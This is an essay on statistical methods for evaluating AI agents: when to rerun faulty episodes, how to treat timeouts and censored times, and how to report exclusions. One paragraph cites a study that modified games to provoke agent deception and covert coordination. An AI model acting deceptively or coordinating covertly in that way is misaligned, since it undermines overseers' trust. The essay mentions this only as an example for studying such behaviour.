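1. Rerun only after a fault, and identify faults without looking at the outcome.
2. Fix the number of reruns in advance. If a fault interrupts the last one too, the result is missing.
3. Keep the original record alongside the replacement.
4. If a fault may have affected both conditions, rerun both.

In *Grounded Recursive Self-Improvement of Robot Agents* (2026), a vision service went offline, the agent replied that vision was down, and the grader recorded a failure. The experimenters now treat any episode with a connection error to that service as inconclusive, "whatever its outcome", so they check successes as well as failures for this fault. Their first run had counted 30 episodes with connection errors to the model as failures. Since then, they rerun episodes with infrastructure faults and never count the faulty attempts.

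In *Trust and Task Completion in the World of Consumer AI Agents*, Olieslagers, Pujol and colleagues (2026) apply a similar rule to personal assistants that run errands in a simulated world. They rerun an episode with the same configuration and task when the test setup determined its outcome. They leave an episode unmeasured, without rerunning it, when two graders disagree about it.

They also reran 53 of the 882 runs of one model, GLM 5.3 Flash, because a server other than the intended one had handled part of the work. They allowed up to three reruns of each, never needed more than two, and kept the originals on record. The rule doesn't depend on the outcome, but it may still favor short runs, because a long run makes more requests and so has more chances to reach the wrong server. Dropping the affected runs instead didn't change any of the main comparisons, but it favors short runs in the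 same way.

Inspect, the evaluation software of the UK's AI Security Institute, can retry any episode that ends in an error, up to a limit the evaluator sets, and keeps the original errors in the log. Its documentation page *Handling Errors* warns that if a bug in the agent affects only certain inputs, those inputs will be retried more often, which may raise their success rate. It advises checking whether retried episodes have different results from the rest. In a paired comparison, the evaluator can also check how the other condition did on the same tasks, which helps separate the effect of retrying from the difficulty of the tasks.

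Unlimited retries may also never end. The documentation describes episodes that hang until someone kills the process, then hang again on every retry. Inspect lets the evaluator close such episodes as errors. It can also block this if too many episodes were in progress, since that suggests an outage.

*Relic* (2026), a study of groups of cooperating agents, resumes an interrupted run from its last checkpoint instead of restarting it. It uses the same random seed and keeps the earlier partial results. If the checkpoint restores the full state, the run keeps whatever good or bad luck it has had so far, which avoids most of the bias of a rerun. *Relic* also pauses all remaining launches when a provider goes down, so that one outage doesn't interrupt many more episodes.

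Rerunning only the runs that an outage interrupted can inflate the success rate. Suppose half of all runs win quickly and the other half take a long time and lose, and an outage strikes after the quick wins have finished. If the evaluator replaces only the interrupted runs, half of the replacements win, and the measured success rate is 75% instead of 50%. *Do Coding Agents Need Executable World Models, Simplification, and Verification* (Rodionov, 2026) tested coding agents on 25 puzzle games and avoided this bias by rerunning the whole block of 25 instead of only the interrupted games.

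That works when the outage is over by the time the block runs again. If each game has an independent risk of interruption, repeating the block until all 25 games finish is no better than rerunning them one by one. In both cases, the evaluator keeps only uninterrupted runs, which tend to be short.

Rerunning both conditions also requires enough budget for both. If an evaluator decides whether to run B after seeing A's result, which B runs are missing can depend on that result. *Evaluating Budgeted Context Projection with Unexecuted Companion Runs* (2026) therefore recommends reserving resources for both runs before observing either, and doing the second run regardless of whether the first hit its cap or was correct.

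In *Language–Action Decoupling*, Zhang, Febbo and Saini (2026) simulated a trading firm in which an AI manager divides money between two traders. Their software ends an episode if the model's reply breaks the required format. This happened once in 61 attempts under one of their two setups, and they discarded that episode and reran it. The rules above would not allow this rerun, because the model's own behavior caused the stop. But their outcome was the gap between the two traders' shares, which has no natural value for a broken episode.

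They disclose the rerun and say that it limits their results to episodes with valid replies. The disclosure also lets a reader work out how much the rerun could matter. The main comparison is between 24 episodes with mild instructions from the firm's founder and 36 with harsher ones, and the average gap differed by 0.302. Because the gap can't exceed 2.0 units, a single episode could have changed that difference by at most 2.0/24, or 0.083, so the rerun can't explain the result.

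### Using the time to success

When an episode hits a 60-minute cap, the agent's time to success is known only to be longer than 60 minutes. Statisticians call such an observation right-censored. Observations measured in steps can be right-censored too. *Evaluation of Multi-Turn Consistency in LLM Agents* (2026) let an agent end its episode by making a claim at any of 20 steps, and treats agents that never did so as right-censored at step 20.

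That study uses the Kaplan–Meier method, the standard tool for censored times. At each step, the method calculates the share of agents still running that continue past that step, then multiplies these shares together to get a curve. The study also fits a model of the hazard, the probability of claiming at a given step among agents that have not yet claimed.

Success needs more care because an agent can also finish with a wrong result. A wrong result is a competing event, meaning that the episode can no longer succeed once the agent has submitted it. Treating it as censored would assume that the agent might still have succeeded later, as an agent that was still running might have.

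In the 200-task example, suppose 40 of B's episodes had succeeded halfway to the cap, 40 had ended with a wrong result, and 120 were still running. In the second half, 40 more succeeded and 80 hit the cap. If the wrong results are treated as censored, the Kaplan–Meier estimate of the success rate is 1 − (160/200) × (80/120), or 46.7%. But B solved only 80 of its 200 tasks, or 40%.

When every episode could run to the same cap, the right curve is simple. At each point in time, it shows the number of successes so far divided by the number of episodes launched. With invented times for the example, it might look like this:

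| Share of the time limit used | Solved by A | Solved by B | B − A, in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| 25% | 45 | 15 | −15.0 |
| 50% | 70 | 40 | −15.0 |
| 75% | 84 | 61 | −11.5 |
| 100% | 90 | 80 | −5.0 |

The last row is the all-launched difference, and the other rows show the result under tighter caps. In the final quarter, B solved another 19 tasks and A another 6. If those rates continued, B would overtake A soon after the cap. The curve can't show whether they would continue, but it is a good reason to run the agents for longer.

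If outages stop some episodes before the cap, simple division no longer works. The evaluator can instead add up, over each moment *u* at which an episode succeeded,

(share not yet ended by a success or a wrong result just before *u*) × (successes at *u* / episodes still running just before *u*).

This is the Aalen–Johansen estimator. The share in the first factor is also calculated from the episodes still running at each earlier moment, so an interrupted episode counts only until its interruption.

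Suppose that of 100 runs, 50 succeed at 10 minutes and the other 50 would fail at 20, but an outage kills 10 of the slow runs. Dropping the killed runs gives 50 successes out of 90, or 55.6%. The estimator gives the correct 50%, because all 100 runs were still going when the successes occurred. It corrects for long episodes' greater exposure to faults. It still relies on the assumption that a fault at a given moment is equally likely to hit a running episode that would have succeeded and one that would not.

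### Comparing solution times under a cap

AI researchers met these problems more than thirty years ago, in experiments on programs that learned from their own past solutions to search faster. Segre, Elkan and Russell (1991), in *A Critical Look at Experimental Evaluations of EBL*, showed with an invented example that the time limit could decide whether learning seemed to help. These are the times, in milliseconds, that each version needs when the limit is long enough:

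| Problem | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Without learning | 100 | 200 | 300 | 900 | 6,000 |
| With learning | 100 | 275 | 600 | 1,560 | 1,078 |

Learning slows the program slightly on the easier problems and saves almost five seconds on the last. The next table shows the total time in seconds under different limits, first without learning and then with it. "Limit charged" means that an unsolved problem counts as taking the full limit.

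| Limit per problem | Limit charged | Problems both solved | Double limit charged |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 second | 2.50 / 2.98 | 0.60 / 0.98 | 3.50 / 4.98 |
| 1.5 seconds | 3.00 / 3.48 | 0.60 / 0.98 | 4.50 / 4.98 |
| 3 seconds | 4.50 / 3.61 | 1.50 / 2.54 | 7.50 / 3.61 |
| Long enough for all | 7.50 / 3.61 | 7.50 / 3.61 | 7.50 / 3.61 |

When unsolved problems are counted as taking the full time limit, learning seems to take 19% more time at a one-second limit and 20% less at three seconds. Pair exclusion, which keeps only the problems that both versions solved, makes learning look more than 60% slower at all three of the shorter limits. Segre and colleagues note that this method is often stable as the limit changes but is biased against learning, because it drops the problems on which learning helps most. If an evaluator raises a cap and the result after pair exclusion stays the same, that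 therefore doesn't show the cap is harmless unless the number of unfinished episodes also falls.

The last column uses PAR-2, the penalized score by which the SAT Competition ranks programs that solve logic formulas. PAR-2 counts an unsolved problem as twice the time limit. The heavier penalty makes it harder to win by being quick on easy problems and giving up on hard ones. The ranking still depends on the limit, and in this example it changes at the same place as before. For agents, a wrong result needs the same penalty as a timeout. Otherwise, an agent that submits a wrong result after ten seconds scores better than one that works until the time limit.

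Etzioni and Etzioni (1994), in *Statistical Methods for Analyzing Speedup Learning Experiments*, responded with paired tests that avoid this bias. With a limit of one second, the version without learning solved Problem 4 in 900 milliseconds and the other was still running when its time was censored, so the version without learning was faster. Both times for Problem 5 were censored, so either version could have been faster. Experimenters usually dropped such pairs, but Etzioni and Etzioni count them as evidence against the experimenter's hypothesis.

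Here is how that works with ten invented tasks and a cap of 60 minutes, where the evaluator wants to show that B is faster than A:

| Result | Tasks | Counts for |
|---|---|---|
| Both solved it, B sooner | 7 | B |
| B solved it in 50 minutes, A hit the cap | 1 | B |
| Both solved it, A sooner | 1 | A |
| Both hit the cap | 1 | A |

B wins 8 of 10 tasks. If the agents were equally fast, B would win at least that many with probability 56/1,024, or 0.055. Dropping the task that neither agent finished gives 8 of 9 and *p* = 0.020. Pair exclusion also drops the task that only B solved in time, which leaves 7 of 8 and *p* = 0.035. Both *p*-values are below 0.05 only because the calculations leave out the task that neither agent finished, which A might have won.

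Without the cap, B would win either 8 or 9 of the ten tasks, for a *p*-value of 0.055 or 0.011. The conservative test always uses the higher value, so if its result is significant, the result without the cap would be too. If its result is not significant, the uncapped result might still be, and Etzioni and Etzioni suggest repeating the experiment with a higher limit or more problems.

This test, called the sign test, does not account for how much faster one side was. In one of their comparisons, a planning program took 685 seconds in total with learned rules and 4,391 without. It was faster with the rules on 48 problems and slower on 41, so the sign test gave *p* = 0.309. Their adaptation of the signed-rank test, which gives larger differences more weight, gave *p* = 0.006. But it works with less censoring. At a significance level of 1%, the sign test cannot find a significant difference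 if the supposedly faster system hits the limit on more than about 40% of problems. For the signed-rank test, the threshold is about 20%. Cohen and Kim (1993), in *A Bootstrap Test for Comparing Performance of Programs When Data Are Censored*, proposed an alternative based on resampling, which Etzioni and Etzioni describe as more sensitive.

These experiments recorded each problem as solved or unsolved at the limit, so using the sign test for agents requires deciding how to score wrong results. If A submitted a wrong result and B solved the task, B wins, because A's episode can never succeed. If both submitted wrong results, the pair is a tie. If A was wrong and B hit the cap, B might still have solved the task, so a conservative evaluator trying to show that B is faster would not count that pair for B.

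## Fixing the exclusion rule in advance and reporting it

An evaluator who has already seen the results can pick the winner by choosing how to treat the unfinished episodes. In the 200-task example, B is 5.0 points behind if unfinished episodes count as failures, 13.7 points ahead if each condition excludes only its own, and 1.7 points ahead if both episodes in an affected pair are excluded. Someone who has spent months building B will find good arguments for the second rule. It also gives the lowest *p*-value, 0.02 in a standard test for two separate proportions, while the differences under the other two rules are not significant.

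Even an honest evaluator can do this, since the faults that a hopeful evaluator finds in B's log may all be real. Writing the rule down before the first episode removes most of this freedom. Publishing the counts lets readers check whether the evaluator followed the rule and apply a different one if they disagree with it.

### What to fix before the first episode

The plan should settle six things:

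1. Every cap, and whether it is part of the test or only a safeguard.
2. The list of terminal reasons, how each one counts, and how to count an ending that is not on the list.
3. Who or what assigns the reasons, and whether they can see the condition and the grade.
4. The main denominator, meaning the episodes or pairs that the headline difference covers.
5. The number of reruns allowed, and the faults that permit one.
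6. What to report if too few pairs survive.

Evaluators easily forget to say how they treat episode endings that their exclusion rule doesn't list. For their breakdown of Terminal-Bench results, Buchanan and colleagues kept only passes, wrong answers and agent timeouts, and so excluded episodes that ended any other way. The opposite default is to count an ending as a failure unless it is on a list of faults. The choice matters most for the newer condition, which is more likely to break in a way nobody foresaw.

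A rule fixed in advance can also require a judgment later. *CRM-Agent-Bench* (2026), which tests agents that operate business software, keeps a timeout in the results as a failure if a person has verified that the agent was not converging. A plan with such a rule should name that person in advance.

Kadu, Gopal and colleagues (2026), in *EnvOS*, followed an unusually complete plan. They tested agents on office tasks in which a fact changes midway, such as the location of a clinic session after the agent has looked it up. Before each block of runs, they wrote a table of which endings would count and which would require replacing the episode, with at most two replacements per planned episode and six per block. They judged whether an episode was valid before checking whether it succeeded. Running out of permitted actions counted as a failure. The software would not run if any frozen file had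 changed.

The plan also had a rule for incomplete blocks. In one block with Claude Sonnet 5, only 21 of 51 planned episodes had counted by the cutoff, so Kadu and colleagues drew no inference from it. Without that rule, they would have had to decide whether 21 episodes were enough after seeing their results. But such a rule can be too strict. Khatchadourian lost a planned test because a few outcomes were missing, as did Zhang, Xu and Chen. A more practical plan sets a minimum number of complete pairs, below which researchers report the counts and the missing-outcome bounds without a test.

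Some exclusions can be made before any episode runs, so the results can't influence them. *SkillJuror* (Chen, Guo and colleagues, 2026) compared two layouts of the same written instructions, one long file and a short file that points to supporting files. The study removed 6 of 88 tasks from every condition beforehand and listed a reason for each. Two needed outside credentials, and in four the single-file version exceeded 100,000 tokens. This is fair to both layouts, but the results then leave out very long instructions, where splitting the file may help most.

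No plan anticipates every fault. *Clean Engineering, Unstable Measurement* (2026), a test of how reliably language models serve as observers, includes a register that lists every exclusion, what happened to the data and what the researchers still had to provide to readers. One entry covers 100 calls that produced no valid reading because a setting never reached the provider and every response hit the token limit. The researchers excluded all 100, fixed the defect and froze a new version of the plan. A dated entry like this lets readers judge whether the exclusion was reasonable.

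### Locking the rules after collecting the data

Evaluators sometimes write the rules only after the episodes have run. *Externalise the Memory* (Tu, 2026) tested whether lessons from past attempts help a simulated robot arm reach a cube more when training builds them into the model or when the model looks them up during the task. Tu registered the hypotheses before training and ran 100 episodes per version, then wrote the final analysis rules after collecting the data but before anyone had calculated a *p*-value. The main test would be McNemar's if the recorded starting positions matched across versions, and a test for separate samples if they did not.

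This kind of lock prevents an analyst from running both tests and reporting the better result. In one of Tu's comparisons, McNemar's test gave 0.046 and the other test 0.054, on either side of the usual 0.05. (Neither was significant, because Tu had registered a threshold of 0.020.)

It offers much less protection against choosing a rule because of which version it favors, since the success counts were already visible in the logs. Anyone who sees 49 successes in 100 for one version and 26 in 100 for another knows which is ahead and can roughly guess the result of a test. This is a serious weakness for exclusion rules, because an analyst can choose among the three differences in the 200-task example without calculating any *p*-values.

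Tu also discloses that the check on starting positions was bound to fail because the recordings did not store the cube's position before the first movement. Tu could have known this when writing the rule, so the choice of the test for separate samples was in effect already made. Tu relies instead on both tests leading to the same conclusion in every comparison, which is better evidence than the rule having been fixed in advance.

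When a rule is added after the results are known, the original count can remain the main result, with the new count reported beside it. Tu did this after a later discovery that the simulator reset itself after 24 seconds. The controlling software did not detect the reset, so longer episodes continued from a new starting position. After the main results were known, Tu registered a second count that ignores successes after the reset. This reduces successes from 49 to 48 for the version that looks up lessons and from 15 to 12 for the same model without them, which widens the gap from 34 to 36 points.

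Evaluators can also report results under alternative rules even when they fixed the main rule in advance. Nguyen recalculated four comparisons of coding agents under three other rules each, treating runs that hit the time limit as missing or counting one side's infrastructure faults as unsolved. None of the twelve results was significant. The estimate for the version without its earlier reasoning ranged from −2.2 to −1.3 points, and the other three estimates changed by at most about 0.2 points. Olieslagers and colleagues found that excluding every run in which the simulated user made an error changed none of their results by more than 2 points.

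### What evaluation software leaves out

Most evaluation software doesn't display the counts that a reader would need. Masters, Liu and Albrecht (2026), in *Rollout Cards*, inspected the code of 50 popular repositories for testing and training agents and language models. None showed the number of failed, errored or skipped runs beside the headline score. Masters and colleagues sorted the repositories by what happens to those runs:

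| Treatment of failed runs | Entries |
|---|---|
| Dropped, with no visible counter | 31 |
| Absorbed into the score | 11 |
| Logged somewhere, but not beside the score | 9 |

The entries add up to 51 because one repository handles failures differently in two of its tests.

Benchmarks can therefore score the same kind of crash differently. The code for WebArena, a benchmark of web tasks, drops any task that raises an error and averages the scores of the remaining tasks. The benchmark code for aider, a coding assistant, keeps a run that raises an error in the total and counts it as a failure.

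The audit covers software, not papers, and a careful author can publish counts that the software doesn't print. Masters and colleagues also chose the repositories by category, so the result is not an estimate for all agent research. It still suggests that an evaluator who copies only the headline score will usually omit the counts.

Masters and colleagues propose publishing a "rollout card" with every set of results (a rollout is an episode). The card preserves the record of each episode, including failures and cancellations, and lists each rule that turned those records into a score. Each rule comes with a *drops manifest*, which records the rows and fields the rule used, the exclusions it applied and the information it discarded. For the own-finished difference in the 200-task example, the manifest would list 30 excluded episodes for A and 80 for B. A reader could then apply pair exclusion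 to the same records without rerunning either agent. As Masters and colleagues acknowledge, a card doesn't prevent selective reporting, so a plan written in advance is still needed.

To show how much the rules matter, they rescored published outputs, changing only the rules. The largest shift was 20.9 percentage points, on a benchmark built from machine-learning competitions. The pass rate was 34.2% if a submission only had to beat the median and 13.3% if it had to earn a gold medal. That shift comes from the definition of success, not from missing runs.

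In their smaller example with missing runs, SWE-agent and Agentless used the same GPT-4o model on the 500 tasks of SWE-bench Verified. SWE-agent submitted no patch on 50 tasks and Agentless on 4. Agentless leads by 15.6 points if tasks without a patch count as failures, and by 13.3 points if each system's score excludes the tasks on which that system submitted no patch.

### A model accounting table

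Medical researchers have a standard for reporting such losses. The *CONSORT 2025 statement* contains a 30-item checklist for randomized trials and a diagram of how participants move through them. Under one item, researchers report for each group how many people were assigned to it, how many received the intended treatment and how many entered the main analysis. The companion *CONSORT 2025 explanation and elaboration* says this is because people excluded after assignment "are unlikely to be representative of all participants in the study".

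For agents, the equivalents are the episodes launched, the episodes that ran the intended version, and the episodes in the headline denominator. Suppose that in the 200-task example a step cap that is part of the test ended 20 of A's unfinished episodes and 60 of B's, and equipment faults ended the rest. The plan counts caps as failures and drops the whole pair after a fault. The accounting table would be:

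| | A | B |
|---|---|---|
| Episodes launched | 200 | 200 |
| Ran the intended version | 200 | 200 |
| Finished, success | 90 | 80 |
| Finished, failure | 80 | 40 |
| Unfinished, step cap | 20 | 60 |
| Unfinished, provider outage | 7 | 14 |
| Unfinished, container crash | 3 | 6 |
| Reruns | 0 | 0 |
| Pairs kept for the main result | 175 | 175 |
| Pairs in which both finished | 118 | 118 |

These totals are not enough to check the result of pair exclusion, because they don't show which of A's outcomes belong with which of B's. From the success, failure and unfinished totals alone, the both-finished difference could be anywhere from −44.4 to +77.8 points. The cross-table of joint outcomes settles it:

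| | B: success | B: finished failure | B: step cap | B: fault | Total for A |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **A: success** | 70 | 8 | 9 | 3 | 90 |
| **A: finished failure** | 10 | 30 | 32 | 8 | 80 |
| **A: step cap** | 0 | 1 | 15 | 4 | 20 |
| **A: fault** | 0 | 1 | 4 | 5 | 10 |
| **Total for B** | 80 | 40 | 60 | 20 | 200 |

A reader can now recompute the difference under any of these rules:

| Rule | B | A | B − A, in points |
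|---|---|---|---|
| Count every unfinished episode as a failure | 80/200 | 90/200 | −5.0 |
| Drop each condition's own unfinished episodes | 80/120 | 90/170 | +13.7 |
| Drop the pair if either episode is unfinished | 80/118 | 78/118 | +1.7 |
| Count caps as failures and drop the pair after a fault | 80/175 | 87/175 | −4.0 |
| Count caps as failures and leave faults unknown | 80 to 100 of 200 | 90 to 100 of 200 | −10.0 to +5.0 |

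The planned result, −4.0, uses the nine cells in which neither episode had a fault. The discordant pairs in those cells, 17 for A and 10 for B, give an exact *p*-value of 0.25.

When only a few episodes are lost, an evaluator can name the tasks. *Self-Programmed Execution for Language-Model Agents* (2026) lists five Terminal-Bench tasks on which the grading tests timed out for both the system under study and OpenAI's Codex. All five stayed in the denominator, but both systems scored zero on them, so a reader can see that they add nothing to the difference in scores.

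Six conditions would need 15 cross-tables, and repeated runs don't fit into a cross-table. In those cases it is easier to publish a file with one row per episode, giving the task, condition, run number, terminal reason and grade.

### Judging a comparison that omits the counts

Many comparisons give only two success rates, but readers can still use these to check for missing episodes. On 200 tasks with one run each, every success rate is a multiple of 0.5%. Rates of 66.7% and 52.9% are impossible, so some episodes must be missing from both. With three runs per task, the rates would be multiples of one sixth of a percent. The check works only for simple averages, and a rate that passes it may still have episodes missing.

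The description of the scoring may also contain exclusion rules. *TimeClaw* (2026), which presents an agent for analyzing time-series data, states that its summary leaves out runs that ended abnormally, predictions the software couldn't read and, for some measures, predictions with extreme errors, so there may be fewer scored cases than runs. Removing extreme errors tends to favor the method that makes more of them.

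Partial counts are also useful. In *Fig*, Gu, Wang and Ouporov (2026) modified games to provoke behavior such as deception, then labelled whether the agents attempted it. They report 681 valid labels for 750 episodes on cooperation but only 264 for 360 on covert coordination, so the second rate is less trustworthy. Their table comparing modified games with the originals lists 60 games, of which 57 had labelled episodes for both versions. It doesn't show how many labels were missing for each version, which readers would need to judge the bias.

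Once the reader has some idea of the rule, the direction of the bias is often predictable:

| What the evaluator probably did | Condition that usually gains |
|---|---|
| Dropped each condition's own unfinished episodes | The one with more of them |
| Dropped the whole pair | The one with more unfinished episodes |
| Counted equipment faults as failures | The one with fewer faults |
| Reran unfinished episodes until they finished | The one that needed more reruns |

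If a paper doesn't report which condition left more episodes unfinished, readers may be able to infer it from each condition's average running time, steps or tokens. The condition that uses more of a capped resource probably had more unfinished episodes. These averages can mislead if they also exclude the unfinished episodes.

The reader can then work out how large the loss would have to be to overturn the claim. Suppose a paper reports success among finished episodes as *p*<sub>B</sub> for B and *p*<sub>A</sub> for A, with B ahead. If unfinished episodes should count as failures, B's lead disappears when

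(episodes B finished) / (episodes A finished) = *p*<sub>A</sub> / *p*<sub>B</sub>.

For 52.9% and 66.7%, the ratio is 0.79. B finished only 0.71 times as many episodes as A, which is below that ratio, so A succeeded on more of the 200 tasks. For a closer result, such as 67% and 70%, the ratio is 0.96, and B would lose its lead by finishing just over 4% fewer episodes than A. Losing that many episodes is common. About 4% of runs hit the cap in *Agents' Last Exam*, and 19% timed out in the study by Wiedmann and colleagues.

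Readers can sometimes confirm that a large lead holds even when the cross-table is missing. Agentless leads SWE-agent by 15.6 percentage points, or 78 tasks. SWE-agent failed to submit a patch on only 50 tasks, so Agentless would still lead even if SWE-agent had solved all 50. Pair exclusion would put the lead between 6.3 and 18.4 points, depending on which tasks are missing patches.

A reader should not rely on a claimed difference, even a statistically significant one, if a plausible imbalance in unfinished episodes could erase it and the paper gives no counts to rule that out. This applies especially when the change being tested makes episodes longer or affects when the agent stops. The reader can resolve this by asking the evaluator for the cross-table, which has only sixteen numbers for two conditions and four outcomes.
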